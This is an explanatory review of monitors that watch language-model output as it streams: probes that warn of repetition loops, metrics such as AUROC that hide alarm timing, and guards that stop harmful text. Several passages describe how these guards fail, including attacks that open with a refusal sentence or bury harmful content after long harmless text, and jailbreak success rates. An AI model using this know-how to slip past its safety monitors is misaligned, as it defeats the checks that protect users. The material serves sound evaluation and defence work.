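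An alarm at this point would come before even a false claim in the first sentence. But it would show only that the answer is at risk, not where the false claim will begin, and it doesn't work for every task. When Ashok and May tried to predict wrong multiple-choice answers from the prompt, their probes did little better than chance.

An early alarm also doesn't provide a way to correct the answer. *Detection Without Correction* reports an attempt to steer seven models towards true answers by shifting their activations along the direction the probe had found. The shifts corrected none of the false answers in any model. An operator can instead check the answer before releasing it, or have the model decline the question.

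## Warning before a repetition loop begins

Detectors of false statements mostly react after the claim has begun. Repetition loops are better suited to early warning because their start is easier to mark and, in some models, a probe can detect signs of trouble more than a hundred tokens before the loop begins.

### Why loops start and continue

In a repetition loop, a model repeats the same passage, often until it reaches its token limit. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a small reasoning model that had to divide twelve letters into six pairs and calculate a probability. It counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept working out in different words that each pair is in alphabetical order, and finally repeated one statement endlessly. The paper suggests that when the next useful step is hard to produce, a model falls back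 on an easy one, such as restating a fact.

Each copy of a repeated sentence makes the next copy more likely. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) gave eleven open models up to 200 copies of the same sentence and measured the probability the models assigned to another copy. The probability that a loop continues is the product of the probabilities of the tokens still to come. If each token in a 12-token sentence has a 99% probability of being repeated, the probability of ten more copies is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%. At 99.9% per token, it is about 89%.

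Many services also use top-p sampling, which discards the least probable tokens before drawing one. With p set to 0.9, a token with a probability of 90% or more becomes the only candidate. For half of the sentences that Chen and Wang tested, every token had reached 90% after 5 to 71 copies, depending on the model, and the loop cannot end by chance while the probabilities stay that high.

Operators can discourage loops by penalising tokens that have already appeared, but ordinary text needs repetition too. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) points out that such penalties also affect line breaks and speaker labels. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes a test in which a strong penalty made 22 of 30 attempts at a programming task run to the length limit with increasingly broken code. A monitor that intervenes only when a loop is coming would leave other responses unchanged.

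### How PREWARN tests a monitor

PREWARN, the evaluation protocol from De Negri and colleagues, needs both failing and healthy responses, with the onset of failure marked in each failing one. They collected these responses from three open models (Apertus-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct). Each model answered 3,630 prompts ten times, at a temperature of 0.7 and with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The prompts covered mathematics, programming, medical reasoning and following instructions.

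A response counts as a loop only if it is still repeating itself at the token limit. Claude Sonnet 5 read the responses that reached the limit and quoted the text where each loop began. The onset is the first token of the first copy, before anything has repeated. Four reviewers split up the test responses that had reached the limit and checked them by hand. They overturned 17 of Claude's 1,017 loop verdicts, mostly because the response was working through a long list of cases, such as N = 41, N = 42 and N = 43, and was still making progress despite the repeated wording.

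The first step of the protocol is to choose the most sensitive threshold that keeps false alarms on healthy validation responses within the budget.

The second step runs the monitor on the test responses with this threshold, and the third compares the first alarm in each response with the onset. PREWARN reports the share of loops that the monitor flags, the share of those where the alarm came before the onset, and the median lead. It also reports warning coverage, the share of the last 256 tokens before the onset that the monitor flags.

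The main monitors are linear probes. De Negri and colleagues trained them to give high scores starting 256 tokens before a loop begins, so that they would detect an approaching loop as well as one already under way. A "frozen" probe reads the generator's activations as they are and adds almost no computation.

### Results at different false-alarm budgets

With a 5% budget, the frozen probes flagged at least 99% of the loops on every model, but the timing differed widely. In this table, a positive lead means the alarm came before the onset.

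| Model | Loops tested | Alarm before onset | Same, for random alarms | Median lead | Healthy responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 116 | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens | 5.6% |
| Llama | 284 | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens | 5.4% |
| Mistral | 315 | 26% | 17% | −108 tokens | 5.2% |

The random alarms fire with the same small probability at every token and stay within the same budget. They sometimes fire before the onset by luck, more often on models whose loops start late. The probes on Apertus and Llama clearly do better than the random alarms. On Mistral the advantage is small, and the probe flags tokens just before the onset no more often than tokens long before it. Mistral's activations may contain little sign of a coming loop.

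If a model writes one token every 10 ms and a system takes 200 ms to stop it, the system needs 20 tokens of warning. On Apertus, half of the flagged loops came with at least 172 tokens of warning and 66% came with some warning, so between 50% and 66% came with at least 20 tokens. That share was between 50% and 59% on Llama and at most 26% on Mistral.

Acting on these warnings would also interrupt some healthy responses. About 3.2% of Apertus's test responses were loops, or 32 in every 1,000. The probe would warn of about 21 of those loops and interrupt about 54 healthy responses. Llama loops more often, in 7.8% of responses, so its probe would warn of about 46 of 78 loops per 1,000 responses and interrupt about 50 healthy ones.

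The lead depends heavily on the size of the budget. Each cell below gives the share of flagged loops where the frozen probe's alarm came first, then the median lead in tokens.

| Budget | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43%, −38 | 18%, −250 | 8%, −300 |
| 5% | 66%, 172 | 59%, 137 | 26%, −108 |
| 10% | 75%, 253 | 72%, 368 | 38%, −57 |

On all three models, the typical alarm comes after the loop has begun if the monitor may interrupt only 1% of healthy responses. An operator who sets this limit therefore has to plan for some repetition reaching the user.

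Detecting a loop after it starts saves nearly as much computation as predicting it. De Negri and colleagues also tested a simple text rule that counts how often the latest run of tokens has already occurred. On Apertus, it fired a median of 187 tokens after the loop's onset and flagged 3.2% of healthy responses. The median loop on Apertus has about 3,280 tokens left to run at onset, so stopping it after 187 saves about 94% of them. The frozen probe's typical alarm comes some 360 tokens earlier than the text rule's. The earlier alarm matters more when a user is reading the stream, or when the operator wants to steer the model before repeated text fills its context.

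At the 5% budget, none of the six untrained rules gave warnings much more often than random alarms did. Rules that count repetition can't trigger until at least part of a second copy has appeared. Rules that track the model's confidence are also late, because confidence rises only once the model starts copying.

### How AUROC hides the timing

AUROC ignores timing, which is why the rule that flags only the last token of a response at the length limit does so well. Every loop in this test reaches the limit, so every loop gets a score of 1. On Apertus, about 0.2% of healthy responses also reach it and get the same score, while the rest get 0. A loop therefore beats 99.8% of healthy responses and ties with 0.2%, and since a tie counts as half, the AUROC is

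0.998 + 0.002 / 2 = 0.999

On Llama and Mistral, the rule has a higher AUROC than any of the probes, but its median alarm comes 2,958 tokens after the loop begins on Llama and 3,688 tokens after it begins on Mistral. Even random alarms have an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90 here, because looping responses are longer and give the alarm more chances to fire.

De Negri and colleagues built two artificial monitors from each of three Apertus probes to separate ranking from timing completely. One shuffled the token scores within each response, and the other kept only the highest score. Both have the same AUROC as the original probe because each response keeps its highest score. With a 1% budget, the shuffled monitors fired before the onset on 95% to 96% of flagged loops, and the highest-score monitors on 1% to 2%, a difference that AUROC does not capture. Nobody could deploy the shuffled version, since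 it moves scores from inside the loop to earlier tokens.

AUROC is also a poor guide for choosing between real probes. De Negri and colleagues ranked 27 ways of training a probe by AUROC on validation data and by warning coverage on test data. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.33, where 1 would mean the same order. When they used warning coverage instead of AUROC on the validation data, the correlation with the test ranking was 0.94.

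Medicine has a similar problem. De Negri and colleagues cite an evaluation in which a hospital model for predicting sepsis had an AUROC of 0.87 over all its predictions. The AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, for those made before clinicians had ordered the first relevant test or treatment. The model may have been relying partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

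### More flags do not bring the alarm forward

The "adapted" probes add small sets of trainable weights, called adapters, to the layers below the probe. The adapters change the activations so that a linear probe can read them more easily. The generator has to stay unchanged, so the text needs a second pass through the adapted layers. For a probe at layer 15 of a 32-layer model, this second pass runs about half of the network again for every token.

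On Apertus, adapters at the same layer raised warning coverage from 19% to 52%. The share of flagged loops with an early alarm rose only from 66% to 70%, and the median lead from 172 to 214 tokens. Most of the additional flags fell in responses that the frozen probe had already flagged before the onset, so they did not affect the first alarm. Many came long before the loop. The share of tokens flagged in the region more than 256 tokens before the onset rose from 6% to 35%. On Mistral, the adapted probe at the same layer still fired a median of 76 tokens late.

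If the monitor stops the response at the first alarm, the frozen probe provides most of the benefit with almost no overhead. Adapters may be more useful if the operator wants a persistent signal, for example to decide how strongly to steer the model.

Requiring several flags in a row allows a lower threshold, and the two changes together have a similar effect. On Mistral, requiring 64 flags in a row with a lower threshold raised the frozen probe's warning coverage from 3% to 41%, but delayed its median alarm from 108 to 114 tokens after the onset.

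### Probes on unfamiliar prompts

De Negri and colleagues kept two sources of prompts, competitive programming and medical reasoning, out of training and calibration. On prompts from these sources, the frozen probes gave an early alarm for 46% of flagged loops on Apertus, 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral. The Apertus figure comes from only 24 loops.

The threshold may explain part of this drop, since the frozen probes flagged only about 0.3% of healthy responses from the new sources. Their early-alarm rates on those sources are close to the 43%, 18% and 8% they achieved on familiar prompts with a 1% false-alarm budget. An operator might recover some of the lost warning by recalibrating the threshold on healthy responses from the new source, which requires no examples of loops.

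The adapted probes did better on average but not reliably. On Llama, the adapted probe at its best layer gave an early alarm for 95% of the programming loops and 2% of the medical ones. On Mistral, the corresponding probe averaged 73% across both sources, but the result varied by about 40 percentage points between training runs that differed only in random seed.

The probes may also be partly measuring response length. On Apertus and Llama, a loop typically starts after a normal response would have ended, and the probes flag more tokens in longer healthy responses. De Negri and colleagues did not compare the probes with a timer that fires at the token that only 5% of healthy responses reach. Such a timer might give some warning of late loops without reading any activations, but it would fail on a service whose normal answers are long.

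### How the onset changes the lead

All these lead times depend on which token counts as the start of the loop. Suppose a model writes a 12-token sentence at tokens 401 to 412 and then repeats it until it reaches the token limit. De Negri and colleagues place the onset at token 401. Chen and Wang count a response as looping once a span of at least four tokens has occurred five times in a row and the repetitions total at least 60 tokens, which happens here at token 460. Pipis and colleagues require the same 30-token sequence to appear 20 times, which happens at token 658.

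These two rules are meant for identifying loops, not for locating their start. If someone used them as onsets anyway, an alarm at token 509 would have three different leads:

| Onset convention | Onset | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| First copy begins | 401 | −108 tokens |
| Five copies complete | 460 | −49 tokens |
| Same 30 tokens for the 20th time | 658 | 149 tokens |

The first lead equals the median lead for the frozen probe on Mistral. Under the third convention, the same alarm would appear to give ample warning. The differences between conventions grow with the length of the repeated passage. For a 60-token paragraph, the third convention would place the onset 1,169 tokens after the first copy begins.

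Some loops have no obvious starting point. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* distinguishes tight loops, which repeat a phrase word for word, from soft loops, in which a numbered list continues but its entries become the same answer. A soft loop could be said to begin at the first entry that later recurs or at the first one that adds nothing new.

Even with a fixed convention, the labels contain errors. On Apertus, Claude's onset label was at least 256 tokens from the reviewer's in 13 of 139 loops, and ten of those labels were 380 to 1,250 tokens too late. The frozen probe's median lead was 190 tokens with Claude's labels and 172 after the human check.

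### Longer leads with more false alarms

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, report much longer warnings, averaging 1,306 to 1,872 tokens on eight reasoning models. They built a set of 700 problems that often cause loops, such as logic puzzles and long calculations, and tried to predict loops of whole sentences. Before such a loop, the models often repeated the same ideas in different words and began many sentences with "Wait" or "But".

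Their monitor averages the last-layer activations over each sentence and scores the result with a linear classifier. It adds up the scores with CUSUM and fires when the sum has stayed above a threshold for several sentences. It gave an early alarm on 64–76% of loops but also flagged 24–34% of healthy responses. Firing as soon as the sum crossed the threshold raised the early-alarm rate to 72–86% and the false-alarm rate to 40–62%.

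These leads are not comparable with those from PREWARN. Duan and colleagues average only over loops with an early alarm, while the PREWARN median includes late alarms. They also measure the lead up to the point where the text starts repeating, so it includes any time the model spends repeating itself in different words. Reasoning traces are also long enough to allow leads of this size. Some apparent warnings are probably luck, because if a quarter of healthy responses set off the monitor, a similar share of looping responses may do so before anything has gone wrong.

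Roughly half the examples in the test sets were loops, a much higher share than in ordinary use. On a general set of graduate-level questions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell into sentence loops in 6% of responses. The monitor tested on this model caught 74% of loops early and raised false alarms on 24% of other responses. At those rates, 1,000 responses would produce about 44 useful warnings and 226 false ones. That is too many false warnings for a monitor that ends the response, but it might be acceptable for one that only triggers a closer check.

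The same paper shows that detecting a loop is easier than predicting one. On a 14-billion-parameter model, a linear classifier distinguished sentences inside a loop from normal ones with 99.8% accuracy. When the approach was used on that model to predict loops before they began, it caught 76% of them and also flagged 28% of the responses that did not loop.

### Reasoning that never finishes

A monitor could try to predict much earlier that a response will never reach an answer. Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 200 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The model was still reasoning at the 10,000-token limit on 43.5% of them. It got 11.5% of those unfinished problems right, compared with 96.5% of the ones it finished. The model always output the most probable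 token, which makes loops more common, so the failure rate may be lower in normal use.

A second run used linear probes trained on activations at nine points between tokens 50 and 300. The AUROC was 0.615 at token 50 and did not improve later. A separate comparison of all layers at token 150 gave a best AUROC of 0.608. An alarm at token 50 could save up to 9,950 tokens, far more than any of the loop monitors could.

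The signal is too weak to use, as Oladri and colleagues acknowledge. If the scores of finishing and non-finishing responses follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.61 and a 5% false-alarm rate would catch only about 11% of the failures. The probes may not add anything to a baseline that used only token uncertainty and repetition. They beat it at eight of the nine points, but the average advantage was 0.035, with a p-value of 0.063. Oladri and colleagues also replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with one minus its value, so 0.45 would become 0.55, which tends to lift even a useless probe above chance.

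### Cutting a loop short after it begins

When early warning fails, a detector can still limit the number of wasted tokens. *Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) applies a linear classifier to a reasoning model's activations at the blank line after each paragraph to detect whether the paragraph mostly repeats earlier text. After two flagged paragraphs in a row, or five if they are very short, the system cuts the text and prompts the model to continue with a limited number of tokens.

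On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at temperature zero, the classifier labeled 90% to 94% of paragraphs correctly, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.99. These figures measure how well it recognizes repetition already under way. Paragraphs averaged 32 tokens on one set of mathematics problems. If a model repeats a paragraph of that length, the classifier should first flag the second and third copies, so the alarm comes about 95 tokens after the onset as De Negri and colleagues define it. The alarm can come later because the score rises as repetitions accumulate. In one trace, the score was close to zero at paragraph 209, still below 0.0001 when the same complaint returned at paragraph 255, and 1.0 at paragraph 430.

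Even with the late alarm, the system shortened responses by 25% to 57% across three models and three benchmarks at temperature zero, and accuracy changed by between −2.5 and +1.2 percentage points. Each check takes about 5 ms, while the 7-billion-parameter model takes 39 ms to generate one token, so waiting for the result would slow generation by an estimated 0.4%. Xie and colleagues found that some responses fell back into a loop after the restart, so the monitor has to keep running or the new attempt needs a strict token limit.

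## Stopping harmful text while it is being written

Harmful text is harder to catch early than a repetition loop because its first words are often ambiguous. "To make this compound, you would first need" can lead to a refusal, a textbook explanation or working instructions. Guards for streamed text flag most of the harmful responses in standard tests, often within the first sentence. But most of those responses are harmful almost from the start, so the results are weak evidence that a guard can give a warning before harmful text appears.

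### Recognising harm and forecasting it

Qwen3Guard-Stream was trained to detect the point at which a response becomes harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes two classifiers, one for the user's prompt and another that labels each token of the response as safe, unsafe or controversial. In strict mode, controversial tokens count as unsafe.

According to Lenin and colleagues, the Qwen team created the training labels by sampling continuations from every prefix (the response up to a given token) and having a guard model judge them. The team set the boundary at the earliest prefix from which most continuations were unsafe, and a language model then checked that choice. Every token before this boundary is labeled safe, and every later one is labeled unsafe or controversial.

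Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard, published in April 2026, to forecast harm instead. For a prompt x and the first t tokens of a response, the training target is the expected harm of the likely continuations:

V(x, y₁ … y_t) = E[ O(x, y₁ … y_t, ỹ) ]

Here ỹ is a randomly drawn continuation, and O is the score between 0 and 1 that a safety judge gives the completed response. Nobody can average over all possible continuations, so the team draws M of them and averages their scores:

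v̂_t = (O₁ + O₂ + … + O_M) / M

Suppose the response so far is "To build a bomb, first you must", which contains no instructions yet. If four sampled continuations score 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the target is their average, 0.7. If the response so far is only "The" and the continuations score 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, the target is 0.1. A guard trained this way can raise an alarm before any harmful words appear.

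Both teams create their labels by sampling continuations of a prefix. The boundary method turns the result into a yes or no, while StreamGuard keeps the fraction of continuations that are harmful. If 45% of the continuations were harmful, the boundary method would label the prefix safe and StreamGuard would label it 0.45.

Forecasting also leads a guard to stop some harmless responses, even when the forecast probabilities are accurate. If 70% of the continuations from a prefix are harmful, a guard that stops every response at that point stops three harmless ones for every seven harmful ones. Stopping earlier usually means stopping at a lower probability of harm, so a larger share of the stopped responses would have been harmless.

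Kavumba and colleagues measured a version of this trade-off by changing how they combined the scores. The reference version uses 16 continuations, four from each of four models. With the average score as the target, StreamGuard stopped 92.6% of harmful responses on time, as the test defines it, and wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe responses in a separate test. Using the highest score instead raised these figures to 95.1% and 6.8%, and using the lowest score reduced them to 82.5% and 4.1%.

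The forecast also depends on which models write the continuations. StreamGuard stopped 93.8% of harmful responses on time when Llama 3 8B alone wrote the continuations, and 85.9% when Qwen2.5 7B alone did. A model that often refuses makes a dangerous prefix look safer than a more compliant model would, so an operator should check that the models used for training behave like the one the guard will protect.

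### What "on time" means

The timing test uses 813 unsafe responses from the Qwen team's own test set. Both guards in the table have 8 billion parameters and need two unsafe tokens in a row to raise an alarm. Qwen3Guard-Stream runs in strict mode. The last column shows the share of each guard's flagged responses that it flagged on time.

| Guard | On time | Late | Missed | On time, if flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
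| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 97.6% |

StreamGuard stopped about 22 more of the 813 responses on time than the other guard because it missed fewer of them (last column). When the two guards raised an alarm, they were on time equally often, so the test gives no evidence that forecasting makes the alarm come earlier.

"On time" is also a generous standard. Annotators marked the sentence in which each response becomes unsafe, but not the exact token, so Kavumba and colleagues count an alarm as on time if it comes by the end of that sentence. They chose the end because an unsafe sentence typically begins with neutral words. In 91% of the examples, the marked sentence is the first in the response.

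If the first sentence has 25 tokens and the harmful part starts at token 9, an alarm at token 25 counts as on time, although the model has already written 17 harmful tokens. The 92.6% therefore includes an unknown number of alarms that came after the harmful part had started.

Very early alarms can be misleading because all 813 responses are unsafe, so a guard that flagged every response by its second token would score 100%. StreamGuard does not do this. In the separate test, where the safe responses are worded like harmful ones, it flagged only 4.5% of them, and Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 4.6%. But an alarm at token 2 may still be a reaction to the prompt rather than to the response.

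*Run One, Get Two* measured Qwen3Guard-Stream's delay from the token where the harmful text begins, rather than from the sentence. With false alarms limited to 5%, the median alarm came 7 tokens late. If the model takes 10 ms per token and the stop takes 200 ms, the model writes another 20 tokens after the alarm, so without a buffer on the server the user sees 27 harmful tokens.

### Why a share of the response is not a lead

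Other tests measure how much of a response the guard had read when it flagged the response. Li, Sheng and colleagues (*From Judgment to Interference*, 2025) built the Streaming Content Monitor, which scores each new token and stops the response once it has flagged a set number of tokens, not necessarily in a row. They report a macro F1 score above 0.95 after the monitor has read, on average, the first 18% of the tokens.

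F1 combines precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful responses that the monitor flags:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and safe responses. It measures how accurately the monitor classifies responses, but doesn't account for where the harmful text begins.

The 18% figure gives the alarm's position in the response, not its distance from the start of the harm. In a 400-token response, 18% is token 72. That alarm is 71 tokens late if the harm starts at token 1, and 128 tokens early if it starts at token 200.

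FineHarm, the monitor's dataset, suggests that most of the monitor's alarms are late. Harmful responses to harmful prompts average 416 words. About a third of those words are labelled harmful, and they are spread roughly evenly through the responses. After 18% of an average response, or about 75 words, the model would already have written about 25 harmful words. This estimate is rough because the labelling method marks every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence.

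The share also depends on how long the response would have been without the interruption. *SentGuard* (2026) reports that its guard read 4.7% of the tokens on one benchmark and 26.7% on another, but the average savings it reports imply that the alarm came at about token 22 or 23 on both. The percentages differ because the responses in the first benchmark were about five times as long.

*PGuard* (2026) describes a guard that reads the activations of the model it protects. Of the unsafe responses it detected, the guard flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of their length and 92.3% within the first fifth. These percentages exclude the unsafe responses it missed. They also don't show where the harmful text began, so an alarm in the first tenth may come after the harm has started.

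A guard that scores well on its own dataset may also score less well on others. In *PGuard*'s comparison, the Streaming Content Monitor had an F1 score of 0.97 on FineHarm, but it averaged 0.78 over eight datasets and scored 0.59 on XSTest, which is designed to provoke false alarms.

### Training a guard without onset labels

Marking the first harmful token in thousands of responses takes a lot of work, so *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a guard using only one label per response, harmful or safe. The guard reads the protected model's activations and keeps a running memory of the evidence. It adds less than 0.5 ms per token.

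The simplest way to use such labels is to train the guard to classify the response correctly at the last token. A guard trained this way worked well on complete responses to the WildGuard prompts, with an F1 score of 0.84. But its F1 score fell to 0.51 when a single flagged token was enough to mark a response as harmful, as it is for a live monitor, because its scores before the last token were unreliable.

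Kelp's full training method adds terms that teach the guard to call the first 10 tokens safe and to match the response's label on the last 10. In between, it penalises abrupt changes and any fall in the guard's score. Live F1 rose to 0.83, while F1 at the last token barely changed. On a second set of prompts, live F1 was 0.92.

These terms make the guard more stable, but they do not train it to detect where the harm begins. If a 500-token response turns harmful at token 300, a single jump in the score at token 50 satisfies them as well as one at token 300. Labeling the first 10 tokens safe also encourages a late alarm when a response is harmful from the start.

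Li, Wu and colleagues also tested how a guard affects the text users receive. Without a guard, 16.5% of responses were harmful. When the system replaced any response containing a flagged token with a refusal, the figure fell to 2.0%. Because the test replaces the entire response, it does not count harmful text that a streaming service would already have sent.

A running memory can also make the alarm steadier. In *PGuard*, about 93% of flagged responses kept a score above 0.5 for at least 50 tokens in a row when the guard had one type of memory, compared with 60–69% when it had none. An operator using such a guard could require several flags in a row and lose few detections, though the alarm would come later.

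### Judging the prompt instead of the answer

An early alarm may depend little on the response. Lenin and colleagues found that 97.8% of the 144,721 unsafe responses in their first training set were harmful from the first token. They consider this typical of such datasets, because a model that agrees to a harmful request tends to start answering it immediately. A guard trained on this data can do well by detecting only whether the prompt is harmful.

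They tested for this with 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, but one turns harmful partway through and the other stays safe. A guard that reads the answers should flag only the harmful one. The first version of HaloGuard 2.0, a guard with 0.8 billion parameters, did this:

| Responses flagged | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the harmful one | 13.9% |
| Both | 45.8% |
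| Neither | 40.4% |
| Only the safe one | 0% |

The guard never flagged only the safe response, which it should sometimes have done if it had been classifying the answers and making mistakes. This suggests that its output depended mainly on the prompt the two responses share.

On the harmful responses, this guard's median first alarm came 40 tokens before the onset. That is an excellent lead by the usual measure, twice the 20 tokens that a system with a 200 ms delay needs at 10 ms per token. But the guard flagged 198 of the harmful responses and 152 of their safe counterparts, so about three quarters of its alarms on harmful responses would have occurred even if the answer had stayed safe. A lead is evidence of a warning only if the guard does not flag similar responses that stay safe.

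False alarms on ordinary benchmarks followed the same pattern. In an intermediate version of the guard, 37.4% of them came within the first three tokens of the response.

All but 160 of FineHarm's 12,837 harmful responses follow harmful prompts, but so do 6,091 safe responses. A guard that recognised every harmful prompt and never read a response would reach a macro F1 of about 0.78. The Streaming Content Monitor scores more than 0.95, so it must use some information from the response. The first few words may supply much of it, because they usually show whether the model is refusing.

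The prompt is less useful when an attacker disguises the request. Wang and colleagues tested a small guard from the Qwen3Guard family on jailbreak prompts sent to GPT-4o. The attacks succeeded 55.7% of the time when the guard checked only the prompt, and 30.3% of the time when it also checked the complete response. Checking the response also reduced the share of harmless exchanges about sensitive subjects that the guard wrongly blocked, from 26.2% to 17.1%. However, this guard could check the response only after it was finished.

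A monitor can reasonably use the prompt to decide whether to stop a response. If someone asks for instructions to make a weapon and the model starts to comply, it makes sense to stop it early. But if the prompt alone is enough to decide, an input guard can block the request before the model writes its first token, which gives more warning than any monitor of the output.

### A decision after ten tokens

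*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tried to forecast harm from the first few tokens. Its guard reads the prompt and the probabilities that the protected model gives to the 50 most likely tokens at each step. The guard does not need the model's activations, so it can work with different models.

As with StreamGuard, the training target is the share of sampled continuations that are harmful. Huang and colleagues estimated this share from 16 continuations per prefix. Compared with estimates from 128 continuations, the typical error was 0.07, and 3.6% of the prefixes switched between safe and unsafe.

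They then attacked Qwen3-8B with six kinds of jailbreak, using 100 harmful prompts from each of two collections. Without a guard, the attacks succeeded 53.8% of the time on the first collection and 37.8% on the second. With the 8-billion-parameter version of ProbGuard deciding after ten tokens, no attack succeeded more than 1% of the time on either collection. Qwen3Guard-Stream, given the same ten tokens, let through 16.7% and 2.2%. Part of this gap is expected, because a guard trained to recognise harm should not flag a prefix that contains none yet.

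All the prompts in the attack test are harmful, so a guard that blocked everything would score a perfect 0%. The main results include no false-alarm rate for harmless prompts. Huang and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised F1 on a separate validation set, which does not cap the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic. The guard's training examples also came from harmful prompts.

The guard's forecasts are better evidence that it does more than block everything. On one set of 1,000 prompts, its predicted risk had a root-mean-square error of about 0.12 relative to the sampled risk, compared with 0.34 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. A version that saw the chosen tokens without their probabilities had an error of about 0.13 on the same model, so most of the improvement probably comes from training on forecasts rather than from the token probabilities.

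Whether an alarm at token 10 is early enough depends on where the harmful text starts. At 10 ms per token, with a 200 ms delay and no buffer, the user sees the first 29 tokens. The alarm prevents all exposure if the harmful text starts at token 30 or later. If the response is harmful from its first token, the user sees 29 tokens of harmful text.

### Checking an alarm before acting on it

A guard could also raise an alarm early and then use a slower check to decide whether to stop the response. FreoStream, the guard from Wang and colleagues, does this. When its token-by-token guard flags something, a second version of the same model predicts how the text will continue, reasons about the whole passage and classifies it as safe or unsafe. The system blocks the response only if both checks find it unsafe.

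With GPT-4o as the protected model, FreoStream wrongly blocked 7.2% of harmless exchanges on sensitive subjects, compared with 28.4% for the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model, on which it is built. The jailbreak success rate fell from 17.2% to 12.5%.

The second check accounts for almost all of the improvement on harmless exchanges. Without it, FreoStream wrongly blocked 28.7% of them. The improvement on jailbreaks comes from additional training of the first guard. The second check slightly reduces that improvement, letting through slightly more attacks than the 12.0% that succeed without it.

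The protected model keeps writing during the check. Wang and colleagues measured total running time but not how much harmful text the model produced before a block. The verifier has 0.6 billion parameters. If it writes a token every 4.3 ms (the time a guard of that size needed per decision in the StreamGuard tests), a 100-token check takes 430 ms. A protected model that takes 10 ms per token would write about 43 more tokens in that time. A check of the maximum length, 1,024 tokens, would take 4.4 seconds, and the model would write about 440 more tokens.

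The check therefore reduces false alarms but uses up the advance warning. It suits a service that can pause the stream after the first flag, because most harmless responses would then be interrupted only briefly.

### Responses that turn harmful late

The hardest case for an early forecast is a response that starts harmlessly and turns harmful much later. In an example from Lenin and colleagues, the answer to a harmless question about pesticide toxicity drifts into a synthesis route several paragraphs in. If only 5% of the possible answers take that turn, a perfect forecast after ten tokens is 0.05, far too low to justify an alarm. The risk may become visible only when the model begins to drift, so the guard has to keep forecasting throughout the response. ProbGuard was trained on prefixes of 5 to 15 tokens and continuations of up to 512, so harm that starts later than that may be missing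 from its training targets.

Lenin and colleagues trained HaloGuard 2.0 further on 106,043 new responses to make it read the answers. Each safe response is paired with an unsafe response to the same prompt, and about half of the unsafe ones begin with safe text. The team wrote the safe openings and harmful continuations separately, so they know exactly where the harmful text begins.

A guard can easily learn another shortcut, as an earlier attempt showed. When the safe and unsafe responses came from different models, accuracy on the matched pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but the F1 score on six ordinary benchmarks improved by only 0.16 points out of 100. The guard had probably learned to tell the two models' writing styles apart, so the team then used the same model for both responses in each pair.

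The guard they released averages the weights of the original model and the retrained one. Its F1 score on the six benchmarks is 83.6, up from 72.8, and it raises 38% fewer false alarms. However, averaging undoes part of what the guard learned about timing. In an earlier round of the project, averaging raised the retrained model's F1 score from 76.3 to 81.0 but lowered its onset recall, the team's measure of how well a guard detects the turn to harm, from 72.6% to 47.6%.

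An operator who picks the guard with the best benchmark score would therefore pick the one that misses more of the responses that turn harmful late. Benchmarks contain few such responses, so missing them has little effect on the score. The difference between the guards may be smaller in practice, because the team generated the onset test with the same process as the new training data, which favours the retrained model.

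Attackers can also deliberately make a response turn harmful late. An earlier model in the HaloGuard project failed to flag harmful responses that began with a single sentence of refusal, and another trick was to put the harmful part after a long harmless passage. The new training data includes responses that refuse and then comply. For responses longer than the 2,048 tokens the guard was trained on, the system scores one window at the start and another at the end, so a very long response could still have unscored text between them.

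None of these results gives a trustworthy lead for late harm. The 40 tokens measured on the matched pairs came from the version of HaloGuard 2.0 that mostly judged the prompt. A better test would run the corrected guard on the same pairs, with a threshold that keeps false alarms on the safe responses within a fixed limit, and count the tokens between each alarm and the known onset of harm. Until that is measured, operators should assume no lead. At 10 ms per token, with a 200 ms delay and no buffer, the user sees 20 harmful tokens even if the alarm comes exactly at the onset.

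## Holding text back, stopping it and starting again

Those 20 tokens reach the user only because the server sends each token as soon as the model writes it. A 20-token buffer would hold them back, so it can replace 20 tokens of warning. If the service then restarts the response from an earlier point, the user may still get a useful answer.

### How large the buffer has to be

A buffer of 20 tokens is enough only if the alarm comes no later than the onset. For each token the alarm comes after the onset, the buffer must be one token longer. The table shows the buffer needed for three monitors, again at 10 ms per token and with a 200 ms delay after the alarm.

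| Monitor | Typical delay after onset | Buffer needed | Added wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream on harmful text | 7 tokens | 27 tokens | 0.27 s |
| Itkin's recurrent detector on false statements | about 15 tokens | 35 tokens | 0.35 s |
| Frozen probe on Mistral's repetition loops | 108 tokens | 128 tokens | 1.28 s |

The user waits only once, at the start of the response, and then receives text at the normal speed. A third of a second is a short wait for a chat service. But the alarm delays are medians or averages, so many alarms come later and need a larger buffer. A buffer also can't help with failures that the monitor misses, and Itkin's detector misses about three quarters of false statements at this setting.

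A fixed-size buffer also fails when a check takes longer than usual, because the server releases the text before the verdict arrives. The server can avoid this by releasing text only after the monitor approves it, so a slow check just delays the text.

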